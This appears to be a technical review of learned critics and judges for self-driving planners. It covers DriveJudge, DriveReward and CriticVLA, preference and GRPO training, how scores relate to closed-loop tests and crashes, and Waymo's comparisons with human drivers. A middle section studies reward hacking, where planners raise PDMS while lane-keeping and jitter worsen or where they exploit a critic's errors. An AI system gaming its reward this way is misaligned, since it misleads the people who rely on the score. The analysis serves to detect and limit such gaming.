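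Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on these pairs. Before it, the smaller DriveJudge model chose the preferred trajectory in only 58.82% of pairs, compared with 70.53% for always choosing the human trajectory. Afterwards it reached 80.63%. Many of the training pairs use DriveCritic's labels, which assume the human trajectory is always better, so the training may also have biased DriveJudge towards human-like trajectories.

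### General-purpose models as driving judges

General VLMs have done poorly in both tests. On DriveCritic's original pairs, GPT-5 agreed with the annotator 55.2% of the time and OpenAI's o3 53.3%. On the reduced set, Gemini 3.1 reached 55.45%. Sun and colleagues also list GPT-5 at 55.20% on the reduced set, but they probably copied that figure from the earlier paper, because averaging two runs over 862 pairs cannot produce it.

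These results depend heavily on the instructions. GPT-5 got 55.2% with a general prompt, but 82% on the progress-only pairs with specific instructions based on Song and colleagues' guideline. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, and the team refined the guideline while labelling the test set, so the 82% probably overstates GPT-5's accuracy. Still, many of GPT-5's errors may have occurred because the general prompt didn't explain what the annotator valued. A company could write down its own standards and test a general model with them before paying to train a specialized one.

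GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 are the newest general models tested in either paper, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones. The low scores reflect the models and prompts tested, so they don't show what current general models can do.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests a skill that a judge needs, identifying cause and effect in a driving scene. The best of 13 models, Cosmos-Reason2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% by chance. General VLMs beat models trained to drive by an average of 18 percentage points. Training a model to produce good trajectories evidently doesn't make it good at explaining them, which is a reason to train a judge specifically to evaluate driving.

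### A judge that learns the rules

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built by researchers at Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi EV. Unlike DriveJudge, the model has to estimate the rule scores itself from a single front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation instruction and the trajectory. Once trained, it needs no labelled map or object positions, so a developer could run it on unlabelled recordings.

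A program calculated most of the training labels from NAVSIM's rules. Qwen3.5, a larger VLM, labelled legality, giving 0 for running a red light and 0.5 for crossing a solid line. The legality labels cover traffic lights, which DriveJudge leaves out, but the fixed penalty for crossing a solid line has the same problem as in the van example.

On 5,000 test samples, DriveReward matched the collision label 80.6% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the best open general model in the comparison. It matched the legality label 97.6% of the time, but this measures agreement with Qwen3.5, which may be wrong. Neither figure involves human judgments of the driving.

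Chen and colleagues also had the model choose among four trajectories from an existing planner. This raised the planner's score on the older version of EPDMS from 90.3 to 90.5, while always choosing the best trajectory would have raised it to 93.0. Good planners mostly propose trajectories that are all acceptable, so a judge has to detect small differences between them. A model that misses one collision label in five is not precise enough to do this.

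### Do the new scores change which planner wins?

Sun and colleagues used DriveJudge to score eight versions of existing planners on NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes. All eight scored higher than they did under EPDMS. The lowest score rose from 0.818 to 0.882 and the highest from 0.865 to 0.924. Sun and colleagues suggest that modern planners are more capable than their rule-based scores indicate and that the benchmark may be close to saturation.

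Higher scores are weak evidence for that, because switching off a multiplying rule can only raise a score or leave it unchanged, and DriveJudge also drops the traffic-light penalty. Only two of the eight planners swapped places in the ranking, and their DriveJudge scores were 0.001 apart. On ordinary scenes, EPDMS ranks planners almost the same way without running a VLM. DriveJudge is more likely to be useful in the unusual scenes it was trained on, but Sun and colleagues do not report how the planners rank there.

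Song's team and Sun's team validated their judges only in open-loop tests, against people's opinions of short clips. Sun's team names the lack of closed-loop experiments as the main limitation of their work. Neither team compared its judge's scores with crashes. DriveJudge succeeded at recognising bad driving, but all the clips in its quality test show human drivers, so it has not yet been shown to recognise a planner's mistakes.

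## Using critics to train planners: CriticDrive and reward-based training

A judge such as DriveJudge can find bad driving, but the planner improves only if a developer trains it on the judgements. Developers usually do this in post-training, the stage after a planner has learned to imitate recorded drivers.

A judgement can be used in training as a written correction, a preference between two trajectories, or a numerical reward. Suppose a planner proposes to pass a cyclist at 30 miles per hour with half a metre to spare. A written correction might be "slow to 15 miles per hour and move left". A preference would rank a slower, wider pass above the proposed one. A reward might be 4 out of 10. The correction contains the most information, because it includes what the car should do instead. The reward contains the least, but a program can calculate it for every trajectory the planner tries.

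### Training on preferences

The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes direct preference optimisation (DPO) as the representative method for learning from preferences. DPO uses the same loss as ADV-0's attacker, with the planner's probabilities in place of the attacker's. For each trajectory in a pair, the loss uses the ratio of the trajectory's current probability to its probability before post-training. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the formula's multiplier, $\tau$, is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred trajectory and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22.

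The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it falls even when both trajectories become less likely, if the rejected one drops faster. The planner then shifts towards trajectories that nobody compared.

The pairs can come from several sources. DriveDPO ranks trajectories by combining their similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, because a trajectory can look human and still be unsafe. VL-DPO has a vision-language model choose the preferred trajectory, and TakeAD uses moments when an expert took over from the planner. Any bias in the choices passes to the planner. If the human trajectory always wins, as in DriveCritic's lane-and-progress training pairs, preference training adds little to imitation.

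### Training on rewards: GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the most common reinforcement-learning method in this field. The planner generates several trajectories for the same scene, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$. The advantage of a trajectory is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$

Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original planner. GRPO doesn't need a critic in the standard reinforcement learning sense, a model that predicts rewards, because it uses the group average as the baseline.

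Suppose the planner generates four trajectories near a cyclist, and the reward for each is its Waymo Rater Feedback Score (RFS). The four rewards have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.12.

| Trajectory | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Slows early and gives the cyclist room | 9 | +1.41 |
| Gives the cyclist room but slows late | 7 | +0.47 |
| Hits a parked car | 4 | −0.94 |
| Stops safely on an empty verge | 4 | −0.94 |

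The last two trajectories match none of the trajectories that raters graded, so both get the minimum score of 4. In a test, this only makes the score less informative, but in training it discourages the safe stop as much as the crash. If all four trajectories score 4, every advantage is zero and the planner learns nothing from the scene, even if one trajectory was much safer.

Dividing by the standard deviation also exaggerates trivial differences. If the rewards are 9.0, 9.0, 9.0 and 8.9, the last trajectory gets an advantage of −1.73, so training discourages it more strongly than the crash in the table. To address this, SCORP, one of the methods in the survey, checks how much the rewards in a group vary before using the group.

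### Learning from written corrections

*Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues at Bosch Research, 2026) takes the first approach. It presents CriticVLA, a vision-language-action model, meaning a vision-language model that also outputs driving actions. CriticVLA has about a billion parameters and receives a front camera image, the car's speed and a target point on the route.

In the first stage, the model proposes a rough trajectory. It consists of 20 points a metre apart, which set the path, and 10 points a quarter of a second apart, which set the speed. In the second stage, the same model, with some additional trained parameters, evaluates the rough trajectory as a critic. It marks six risks as true or false (collision, speed, direction, pedestrian, stop sign and traffic light) and writes a recommended action. In one published example, the car is stationary and the rough trajectory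 would have it creep forward. The critic marks the collision and speed risks as true and recommends reducing the speed from 1.4 metres per second to zero. The model then uses the critic's text to calculate a correction to each point of the trajectory.

The critic therefore stays in the car. It runs on every plan, unlike Waymo's Critic, which examines driving afterwards.

#### How a program wrote 12.9 million corrections

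The training set, CriticDrive, contains two kinds of flawed trajectory, both from simulated driving. About 2.02 million are the first-stage model's own proposals, so the critic trains on the kinds of mistakes it will have to correct. The other 10.9 million are damaged copies of 1.06 million expert trajectories.

About 37% of the damaged copies are too fast, at 1.1 to 1.5 times the expert's speed, and another 37% are too slow, at 0.3 to 0.9 times. In 9%, the car moves into another lane, a parking lane or the pavement without good reason. The remaining 16% end in a crash. To create a crash, a program picks an object and a moment of impact, then calculates the speed the car needs to reach the object at that moment. If a parked van is 20 metres ahead, the vehicles' dimensions take up 4 of those metres, and the crash should happen in 2 seconds, the car's speed must be $(20-4)/2 = 8$ metres per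 second.

A second program labels every trajectory by comparing it with the expert's and with the simulator's record of where everything was. It flags a direction risk if the final heading differs from the expert's by more than 7.5 degrees or the path strays more than 2 metres from the expert's. It flags a speed risk if the speed differs from the expert's by more than 20% and by more than half a metre per second. It checks for collisions by testing whether the car's outline would overlap another road user's. The recommended speed is the expert's speed.

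No person judged any of these trajectories. Apart from the collision check and a few rules about the surroundings, the critic learns to detect differences from one expert, so it shares a weakness with average displacement error (ADE). A plan that passes an obstacle on the other side from the expert, just as safely, still gets a direction risk and a recommendation to steer back. The program flagged a direction risk in 37% of the first-stage model's proposals, but many of those deviations were probably harmless, since that model completes about 71% of its test routes successfully without any critic.

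#### How much the critic adds

The Bosch team tested the system on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 simulated routes, each about 150 metres long. The driving score combines progress with penalties for infractions, and the success rate is the share of routes completed properly. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Version | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 87.48 | 70.6% |
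| Second stage without written criticism | 87.49 | 71.06% |
| Written criticism, without the damaged copies | 87.97 | 72.27% |
| Written criticism, full CriticDrive | 88.02 | 73.33% |

SimLingo, the best earlier planner in the comparison, succeeded on 67.27% of routes. CriticVLA beat it by six percentage points, and more than half of that lead came from the first stage. The critic added 2.7 points, or about six routes out of 220, and the written text accounts for 1.2 of those points. Training on the damaged copies added another point, but that version also received twice as many examples per round, so the gain may not come from the copies' variety.

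The effect looks much bigger on 44 routes that the team chose by hand as the most challenging of each type. The success rate on these routes rose from 61.36% to 72.73%, or from 27 routes to 32. If they account for five of the roughly six routes gained in the full test, the critic made almost no difference to the other 176. The critic may help mainly in the hardest scenes, or the team may have happened to choose routes where it helped.

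On the same 44 routes, applying the critic twice gave 33 successes and applying it three times gave 31. Yang and colleagues at Bosch offer a theorem that helps to explain why more criticism does not keep improving the plan. If $Q(A_0)$ is the quality of the rough trajectory, $Q^*$ the best possible quality and $Q(A_1)$ the quality after correction, then

$Q(A_1) \ge Q(A_0) + \beta\,[\,Q^* - Q(A_0)\,] - c\,\rho$

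Here $\beta$ is the share of the gap that the critic closes on its training examples, $\rho$ is the distance from the rough trajectory to the nearest training example, and $c$ is a constant. The team estimates $\beta$ at about 0.1, so a plan of quality 0.7 out of 1 would improve to 0.73 before subtracting the penalty for distance. A corrected plan may be further from the training examples than the rough one, and the penalty can cancel the gain. The proof requires the critic to achieve $\beta$ on every training example, but 0.1 is an average, so the theorem is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee.

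### Poutine, AutoVLA and HMVLM

Based on three entrants to Waymo's long-tail contest, Xu and colleagues argue that it matters which score a developer uses as the reward. All three planners build on versions of the same open model, Qwen2.5, and generate written reasoning during training.

| Planner | Reward | Driving data | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | RFS | WOD-E2E and CoVLA | 7.986 |
| HMVLM | No reinforcement learning | WOD-E2E | 7.736 |
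| AutoVLA | ADE | WOD-E2E, nuPlan and nuScenes | 7.556 |

Poutine won the contest after training with the contest's score as its reward. AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded trajectory, finished behind a planner that used no reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is effective particularly when the reward matches the measure used in the test.

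But the training data, the prompts and the style of the written reasoning also differed. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), the report on the winning planner, shows how much such differences matter. The team first trained a version without reinforcement learning on 83 hours of ordinary Japanese driving from the CoVLA dataset and 11 hours of Waymo's long-tail driving. It scored 7.91. They then applied GRPO with eight trajectories per scene, using the 479 frames for which Waymo had published human grades, and the score rose to 7.99.

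Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.43-point gap between Poutine and AutoVLA, and the rest existed before Poutine received any reward. On the validation clips, leaving out the Japanese driving data lowered the score by 0.17 and leaving out the written captions lowered it by 0.18, so both apparently mattered more than the reward. A fair comparison of the two rewards would require training two copies of one model on the same data, each with a different reward. Xu and colleagues report no such test.

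The 0.08 gain is in RFS, the score that training was designed to raise. Before reinforcement learning, Poutine already scored 8.12 on the validation clips, while the recorded driving scored 8.13. Few people would conclude from this that Poutine drove almost as well as the recorded cars, so a further small rise in RFS is hard to interpret as safer driving.

### How a planner learns the critic's errors

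Let $q$ be a trajectory's true quality and $e$ the critic's error, so that the critic's score is $s = q + e$. If both vary around zero independently and follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected quality of a trajectory with score $s$ is

$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,s$

If the critic's errors vary as much as the true quality does, a trajectory that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, and the other 2 points are error. Choosing the highest-scoring trajectory therefore favors both good driving and errors that inflate the score, and a longer search increases both.

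Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it changes which trajectories the planner produces. A critic may be accurate on the kind of driving it learned from but very wrong on other driving. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a model towards cases where the reward extrapolates poorly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which the reward is the average speed of traffic. Vehicles can learn to block the on-ramps to a motorway, because cars stuck on the ramp no longer slow down the others.

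Similarly, if a critic fails to detect the man on the ladder, a planner trained on its reward would learn that moving over takes time and earns no reward. A planner trained by imitation could at least learn from recordings of careful drivers moving over.

Training would raise the rewarded score whether the planner had found better driving or a fault in the critic, so a higher score alone is weak evidence of safety.

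#### Scoring above the human driver

The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), the predecessor of EPDMS, works in the same way but leaves out lane-keeping, driving direction and traffic lights. *FPD-Drive* (2026) lists the human drivers' average PDMS as 94.8 out of 100. They score 87.5 for progress and at least 99.9 on every other measure, so a planner can beat them only by making more progress.

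*EvaDrive* (2025) presents a planner that does so, with a score of 94.9. Its training used a learned reward model that imitates simulation-based measures of safety and comfort. On Bench2Drive, however, it succeeded on only 40.45% of routes, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues. AutoVLA succeeded on 57.73%, despite a lower PDMS score of 89.1. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different images and probably separately trained versions of each planner. Still, EvaDrive's score of 94.9 does not show that it drives better than a person.

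### When the score rises and the driving gets worse

The most direct measurements come from *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of North Texas and Toyota InfoTech Labs. The paper compares published planners before and after optimisation and measures behaviour that PDMS leaves out. One measure is heading jitter, which is how much the planned direction wobbles, in radians. Lower is better. One of the planners, *ReCogDrive* (2025), combines a vision-language model with a trajectory generator trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulation.

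| Planner | PDMS | Lane-keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive, version 1 to 2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

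All five planners scored higher, but lane-keeping and jitter got worse in four of them. The fifth, NoRD, improved on every measure. It started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary faults to fix. It also can only choose from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, which may have left it fewer ways to exploit the score.

To show the effect of leaving driving direction out of the score, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories that differed only in that one of each pair drove on the wrong side of the road, for 8.8 metres on average. The mean difference in score was 0.00002.

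PDMS misses jitter for another reason. It scores the motion of a simulated car, not the planned trajectory itself. A simulated controller steers a simple model of the car along the trajectory and smooths out much of the wobble. After reinforcement learning, the smaller ReCogDrive's planned acceleration peaked at 2.84 metres per second squared on average, up from 1.14, while the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Because the smoothing kept jerky plans from lowering the score much, training did little to discourage them.

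#### Gains that depend on the controller

Zhu and colleagues then ran closed-loop tests on 288 difficult scenes, with a new plan every half second. In one version, the controller followed the plans as before. In the other, called playback, the car moved exactly as planned. The table gives the change in PDMS after optimisation. TOAD searches for a high-scoring trajectory while driving, without changing the planner's weights.

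| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

For three of the five, a clear improvement with the controller became a clear deterioration with playback. Reinforcement learning cut the number of times Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 with playback. In an earlier playback test, over 80% of its plans had the car slow down soon, but the next plan usually replaced the slowdown with a higher speed, which kept delaying the braking.

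The reversal shows that these planners had learned to drive well through one particular controller. In a car with a different controller, they could lose the gain from reinforcement learning, or even drive worse than they did before it. The reversal does not prove that reinforcement learning made them worse on a road, because the test with the controller is the more realistic of the two. No real car follows a plan exactly.

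#### Evidence from a learned critic

PDMS is a fixed formula, whereas Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a learned scorer in *Improving While Deployed*. They used 11,162 recordings of drivers taking over from the planner in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers often take over too late, so copying them would teach the planner to react late. The team therefore generated alternatives, including the driver's correction shifted up to 2.5 seconds earlier, and trained the scorer to rank them.

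They used the scorer in two ways. The first method adjusted the planner directly to raise the score. The second used the scorer only to pick a better trajectory from the list of alternatives, which the planner then learned to imitate. The test replayed 587 difficult scenes in closed loop and counted a run as successful if the output was valid and the car hit nothing, so the scorer was not used to judge success.

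The original planner succeeded in 70.87% of scenes, and a planner that imitated the recordings succeeded in 75.30%. Training the planner to raise the score directly gave 77.34%, while training it to imitate the scorer's choices gave 81.60%. Ren and colleagues suggest that direct optimisation moved the planner towards trajectories unlike those the scorer had learned from. They do not report how the score changed, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

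Two of their other experiments are consistent with this. Normally the scorer could replace the recorded trajectory only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if an alternative scored clearly higher. Without those limits, it replaced 78% of the trajectories before takeovers instead of 34%, and success fell from 81.39% to 79.36%. Giving the scorer more random variations to choose from lowered success from 81.48% to 78.62%. A wider search should improve success if the scores are accurate, but reduce it if the scorer often rates bad trajectories too highly. The differences are only 12 and 17 scenes, though, and the team gives no margin of error for them.

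### Limiting the damage

A developer can check the planner with a measure that training never used. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the DiffusionDrive trajectories with the newer EPDMS, the gain shrank from 0.029 to 0.003, too little to distinguish from chance. But the smaller ReCogDrive still gained 0.019 on EPDMS while its lane-keeping got worse, because improvements elsewhere outweighed the loss. Reporting each component separately would reveal the drop in lane-keeping. A held-out critic is useful only if it does not share the training critic's errors, and two critics built from the same foundation model might share them.

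Adding terms to the reward closes known gaps. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 receives a penalty when its written explanation doesn't match what it does. The results may not carry over to every version or test. When Wagner and colleagues tested a later model, Alpamayo 2, its plans seldom fully agreed with its reasoning. Adding terms also carries a risk, and Yang and colleagues warn that a planner can raise a combined score by exploiting its easiest component.

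Hard rules can block the worst actions whatever the critic's score. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes filters that override unsafe actions while the car is driving. But a filter can create the same problem as the controller in Zhu and colleagues' tests. If it repairs a dangerous plan before the reward is calculated, the reward doesn't discourage the planner from proposing such plans. Developers could avoid this by penalising the planner each time the filter intervenes.

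Developers can also repair the critic. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes training a model on the flawed reward, then asking people to compare its behaviour with that of a trusted reference model. The method lowers the reward only where it was wrongly high. People therefore focus on faults that training has exposed, which a random sample of driving might never include. The process has to be repeated because the next round of training may expose another fault.

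A closed-loop test with its own definition of success is a stronger check than any of these scores. Chen and colleagues used DriveReward, their learned judge, as the reward for training a planner, and its driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 40.2 to 51.4. DriveReward did not calculate that score, so the rise is evidence that training on its rewards improved the planner's driving. The planner still scored far below CriticVLA's 88, and a critic that helps a weak planner fix common mistakes may be much less reliable once only rare ones remain.

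## How critic scores compare with simulation results and crashes

A critic's score is only indirectly related to crashes. The score has to predict how a planner drives in a closed-loop simulation, the simulation has to predict how the car drives on a real road, and that driving has to predict crashes. Each step loses some accuracy. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the correlations multiply, so three steps with a correlation of 0.9 each give a correlation of only $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ between the score and crashes.

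### From open-loop scores to closed-loop results

In an ordinary open-loop test, every plan starts from the recorded driver's position, so the test cannot show whether a planner recovers after drifting half a metre off course. Cao and colleagues designed pseudo-simulation to test recovery without running a full simulator.

For each scene, they rendered the views from a grid of points around the place the recorded driver reached four seconds later. The points are half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on each side, and five metres apart along the road. The planner makes a four-second plan from the real images and gets an EPDMS score, $s_1$. It then makes a new plan from each rendered point $i$, which gets a score $s_2^i$. The combined score is

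$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}_i\, s_2^i$

The weights $\hat{w}_i$ sum to 1 and are largest for the points nearest to where the first plan ended. If a planner drifts to the left, its score depends mostly on how well it plans from there. The method needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop run.

Cao and colleagues compared these scores with closed-loop results for 83 planners in nuPlan, a simulator in which other vehicles react. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a test with only the first stage. If both scores follow normal distributions, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen planners also does better in closed loop about 85% of the time at a correlation of 0.89, and about 81% of the time at 0.83. Average displacement error (ADE) had almost no correlation with the closed-loop results.

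The correlation of 0.89 is probably somewhat too high. Cao and colleagues chose the weighting and how to combine the two stages partly because these choices gave the highest correlation on the same planners. The 83 planners also include crude ones that just continue their current motion, and planners are easier to rank when some are very bad. All of them received the true positions of other road users, so the comparison did not test perception.

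It also left out three of the nine EPDMS checks (traffic lights, lane-keeping and consistency between successive plans) because nuPlan does not support them in closed loop. A planner that ran red lights without hitting anything could therefore do well on both sides of the comparison.

#### Eight planners on two benchmarks

A later comparison used planners that work from camera images. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the planners:

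| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| PDMS (the combined score) | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.59 |
| Collisions | 0.45 |

PDMS ranked 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order as the closed-loop test. But with only eight planners, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.98. With this few planners, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so the lower three figures could be due to chance.

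The low correlation for collisions depends heavily on one planner, SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but came fifth in closed loop. Without SafeDrive, the correlation rises from 0.45 to about 0.67. Wang and colleagues say that SafeDrive drives too cautiously and loses points in Bench2Drive for being slow. This explanation fits poorly with their description of the test, because the version they used reports slow driving as a separate efficiency figure, though SafeDrive could still have lost points by running out of time.

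The paper aims to test NAVSIM's newer measures, but its headline figure uses the older PDMS. Only five planners in its data have both an EPDMS and a driving score. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.4, but five planners are too few to draw a conclusion. For displacement error, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, while the values in its table give −0.14. Neither correlation shows a clear relation.

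Open-loop scores predict the first few seconds of a drive better than the whole drive. In *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores rose when the closed-loop runs were cut from 15 seconds to 4. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures well among models of the same design, but not across different designs. A developer comparing two versions of the same planner design can therefore probably trust open-loop scores more than someone comparing different designs on a leaderboard can.

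#### What a closed-loop score omits

Closed-loop scores don't count injuries either. Bench2Drive multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A planner that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50 out of 100, the same as one that drives perfectly and stops safely halfway. The formula does not account for impact speed.

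All these correlations are for fixed formulas. Researchers have measured how well learned judges such as DriveCritic and DriveJudge agree with people, but not whether their scores predict closed-loop driving. The nearest evidence is Xu and colleagues' simulator test of the human grades behind the Rater Feedback Score.

### From the simulator to the road

Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, measured its own simulator and reported a realism score of 99.7% (Urtasun, 2025, *Simulator realism*). This is the best-known figure for how closely a simulator matches the road. Urtasun is Waabi's chief executive.

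To get the score, Waabi takes a real drive, rebuilds the scene in its simulator and lets the same driving software continue from the same moment. It then compares the path of the simulated truck with that of the real one:

$\text{realism} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100$

In *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, a syndicated article in Transport Topics, Urtasun says the simulator predicts a truck's position to within 10 centimetres after it advances 30 metres. Waabi runs many thousands of tests, each lasting about 20 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a truck covers 600 metres in one test. If the error grew in proportion to distance, the simulated truck would end up to two metres from the real one. That would be harmless in an empty lane but could matter a great deal beside another vehicle.

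Comparing the simulated truck's path with the real truck's path scene by scene is sensible because it would reveal when the simulator gets the right result for the wrong reasons. Urtasun points out that a simulator could produce the right number of hard brakes even if the simulated truck brakes for pedestrians who aren't there and the real one brakes for bits of tyre.

But an average can hide the rare scenes that matter most. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 tests the simulated truck is off by 0.3%. In the other, the real truck brakes hard and the simulated one drives on, for an error of 20%. The average error is

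$\frac{999 \times 0.3\% + 20\%}{1000} \approx 0.32\%$

and the realism score still rounds to 99.7%. The five examples in Waabi's post show lane changes, merging traffic and an exit ramp, and none of them is close to a crash. Waabi cannot safely stage real crashes to compare with simulated ones, so it has the least evidence of realism for the events it most needs to simulate.

No outside group appears to have repeated the measurement. In the Transport Topics article, Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at rival developer Wayve, calls a 99.7% match a strong result but adds, "Without technical details, its significance is unclear."

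Academic tests of simulators are more independent but much smaller. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared a small-scale car carrying a camera and lidar with its digital copy. The car drove indoors under two kinds of driving software. Pure simulation and tests of the real car with simulated surroundings both simplified important parts of real motion and sensing. Mixing real and virtual elements made what the car perceived more realistic.

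A simulator can also be realistic in one respect and not in another. Cao and colleagues tested a planner trained on real images with rendered copies of the same views. Its score for recognising roads and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its EPDMS fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. When they moved the viewpoint away from the recorded one, recognition hardly changed and EPDMS fell to 44.2. The change in viewpoint affected this planner's EPDMS far more than the image quality did. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict driving on real roads.

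The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) found that studies compare simulation with reality through perception, trajectories and the similarity of sensor data. Some studies make no explicit comparison, and others use a "real" reference that is partly simulated. These measures can show that a simulated car drives like the real one in a given scene, but not that the simulator produces dangerous scenes as often as they happen on real roads.

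### Whether near misses predict crashes

Safety researchers have used near misses as a substitute for crashes among human drivers for decades. The method relies on a stable relation between the two. If near misses of type $k$ occur $n_k$ times per million miles, and a share $c_k$ of such conflicts end in a crash instead, the crash rate is approximately

$\sum_k n_k\, c_k$

Sensors can count $n_k$ within weeks, but the shares $c_k$ have to come from crash records. For now, those records are mostly of human drivers, and the shares for an automated car may be very different.

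Suppose human drivers have 50 near misses per million miles and one crash for every 50 near misses, or one crash per million miles. An automated car that reacts faster might accept smaller gaps and have 100 near misses per million miles, but only one crash for every 500 near misses. Applying the human ratio of crashes to near misses would give an estimate of two crashes per million miles, ten times the true figure of 0.2. Another car could have only 10 near misses per million miles but one crash for every two near misses, because its failures come from not detecting people at all. The human ratio would then give an estimate of 0.2 crashes per million miles, when the true figure is 5.

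A direct test would compare near misses and crashes in the same driverless fleet. Waymo's Safety Impact Hub, a web page that compares the company's crashes with those of human drivers, does not include near-miss counts. Waymo has released clips of its cars narrowly avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, according to Carscoops (*Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*), but selected clips don't show how often near misses happen.

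The hub allows a similar check at the next level of severity. Over the distance Waymo drove, in the same places, human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with an injury and 58 with a serious injury or death, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Waymo had about 183 and 3, or 61 to 1. At the human ratio, Waymo's injury crashes would have included about 10 serious ones, and chance alone would produce 3 or fewer only about 1% of the time. Waymo had fewer serious crashes than the human ratio predicts, but if the relation between mild and serious crashes changes when software replaces the driver, the relation between near misses and crashes may well change too.

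Waymo's mix of crashes also differs from that of human drivers. Its injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human figure, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the human total and nearly half of Waymo's.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, separated rear-end crashes by which vehicle hit the other. Among two-vehicle rear-end crashes serious enough for a police report, a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead in two, and a vehicle behind hit the Waymo car in 13. A near-miss measure based on the gap ahead would be relevant mainly to the first kind of crash. A critic that rewards a larger gap ahead could make the second kind more common by encouraging the car to brake harder than the driver behind expects.

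Time-to-collision does not do especially well in simulation either. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between it and driving score, but they compared only eight planners, and driving score measures much more than crashes.

### Would a careful human have avoided the crash?

Before ReD, Waymo compared its cars with a model of a human driver called NIEON. The name stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", meaning a driver who is sober and watching the road. Real drivers are often impaired or distracted, and Waymo (2022) describes the benchmark as better than a typical human driver.

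NIEON mainly estimates when such a driver would respond. People react quickly to a car that brakes hard and slowly to one that gradually drifts across, so a fixed reaction time would be unfair. Instead, the response time is measured from the moment events begin to differ from what the driver expected, and it depends on how suddenly the situation develops. A separate model then works out the evasive manoeuvre. In Collision Avoidance Testing, Waymo (2022) uses staged conflicts, such as another vehicle running a red light, to compare its Driver with human performance.

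*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) applied NIEON to reconstructions of fatal crashes and put Waymo's Driver in the position of the road user who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In the 16 cases where a conflict still arose, the Driver removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%, so the Driver left less than half as much risk. The Driver did better than NIEON in every case. However, the sample is small, the injury risks are calculated, and the researchers work for Waymo.

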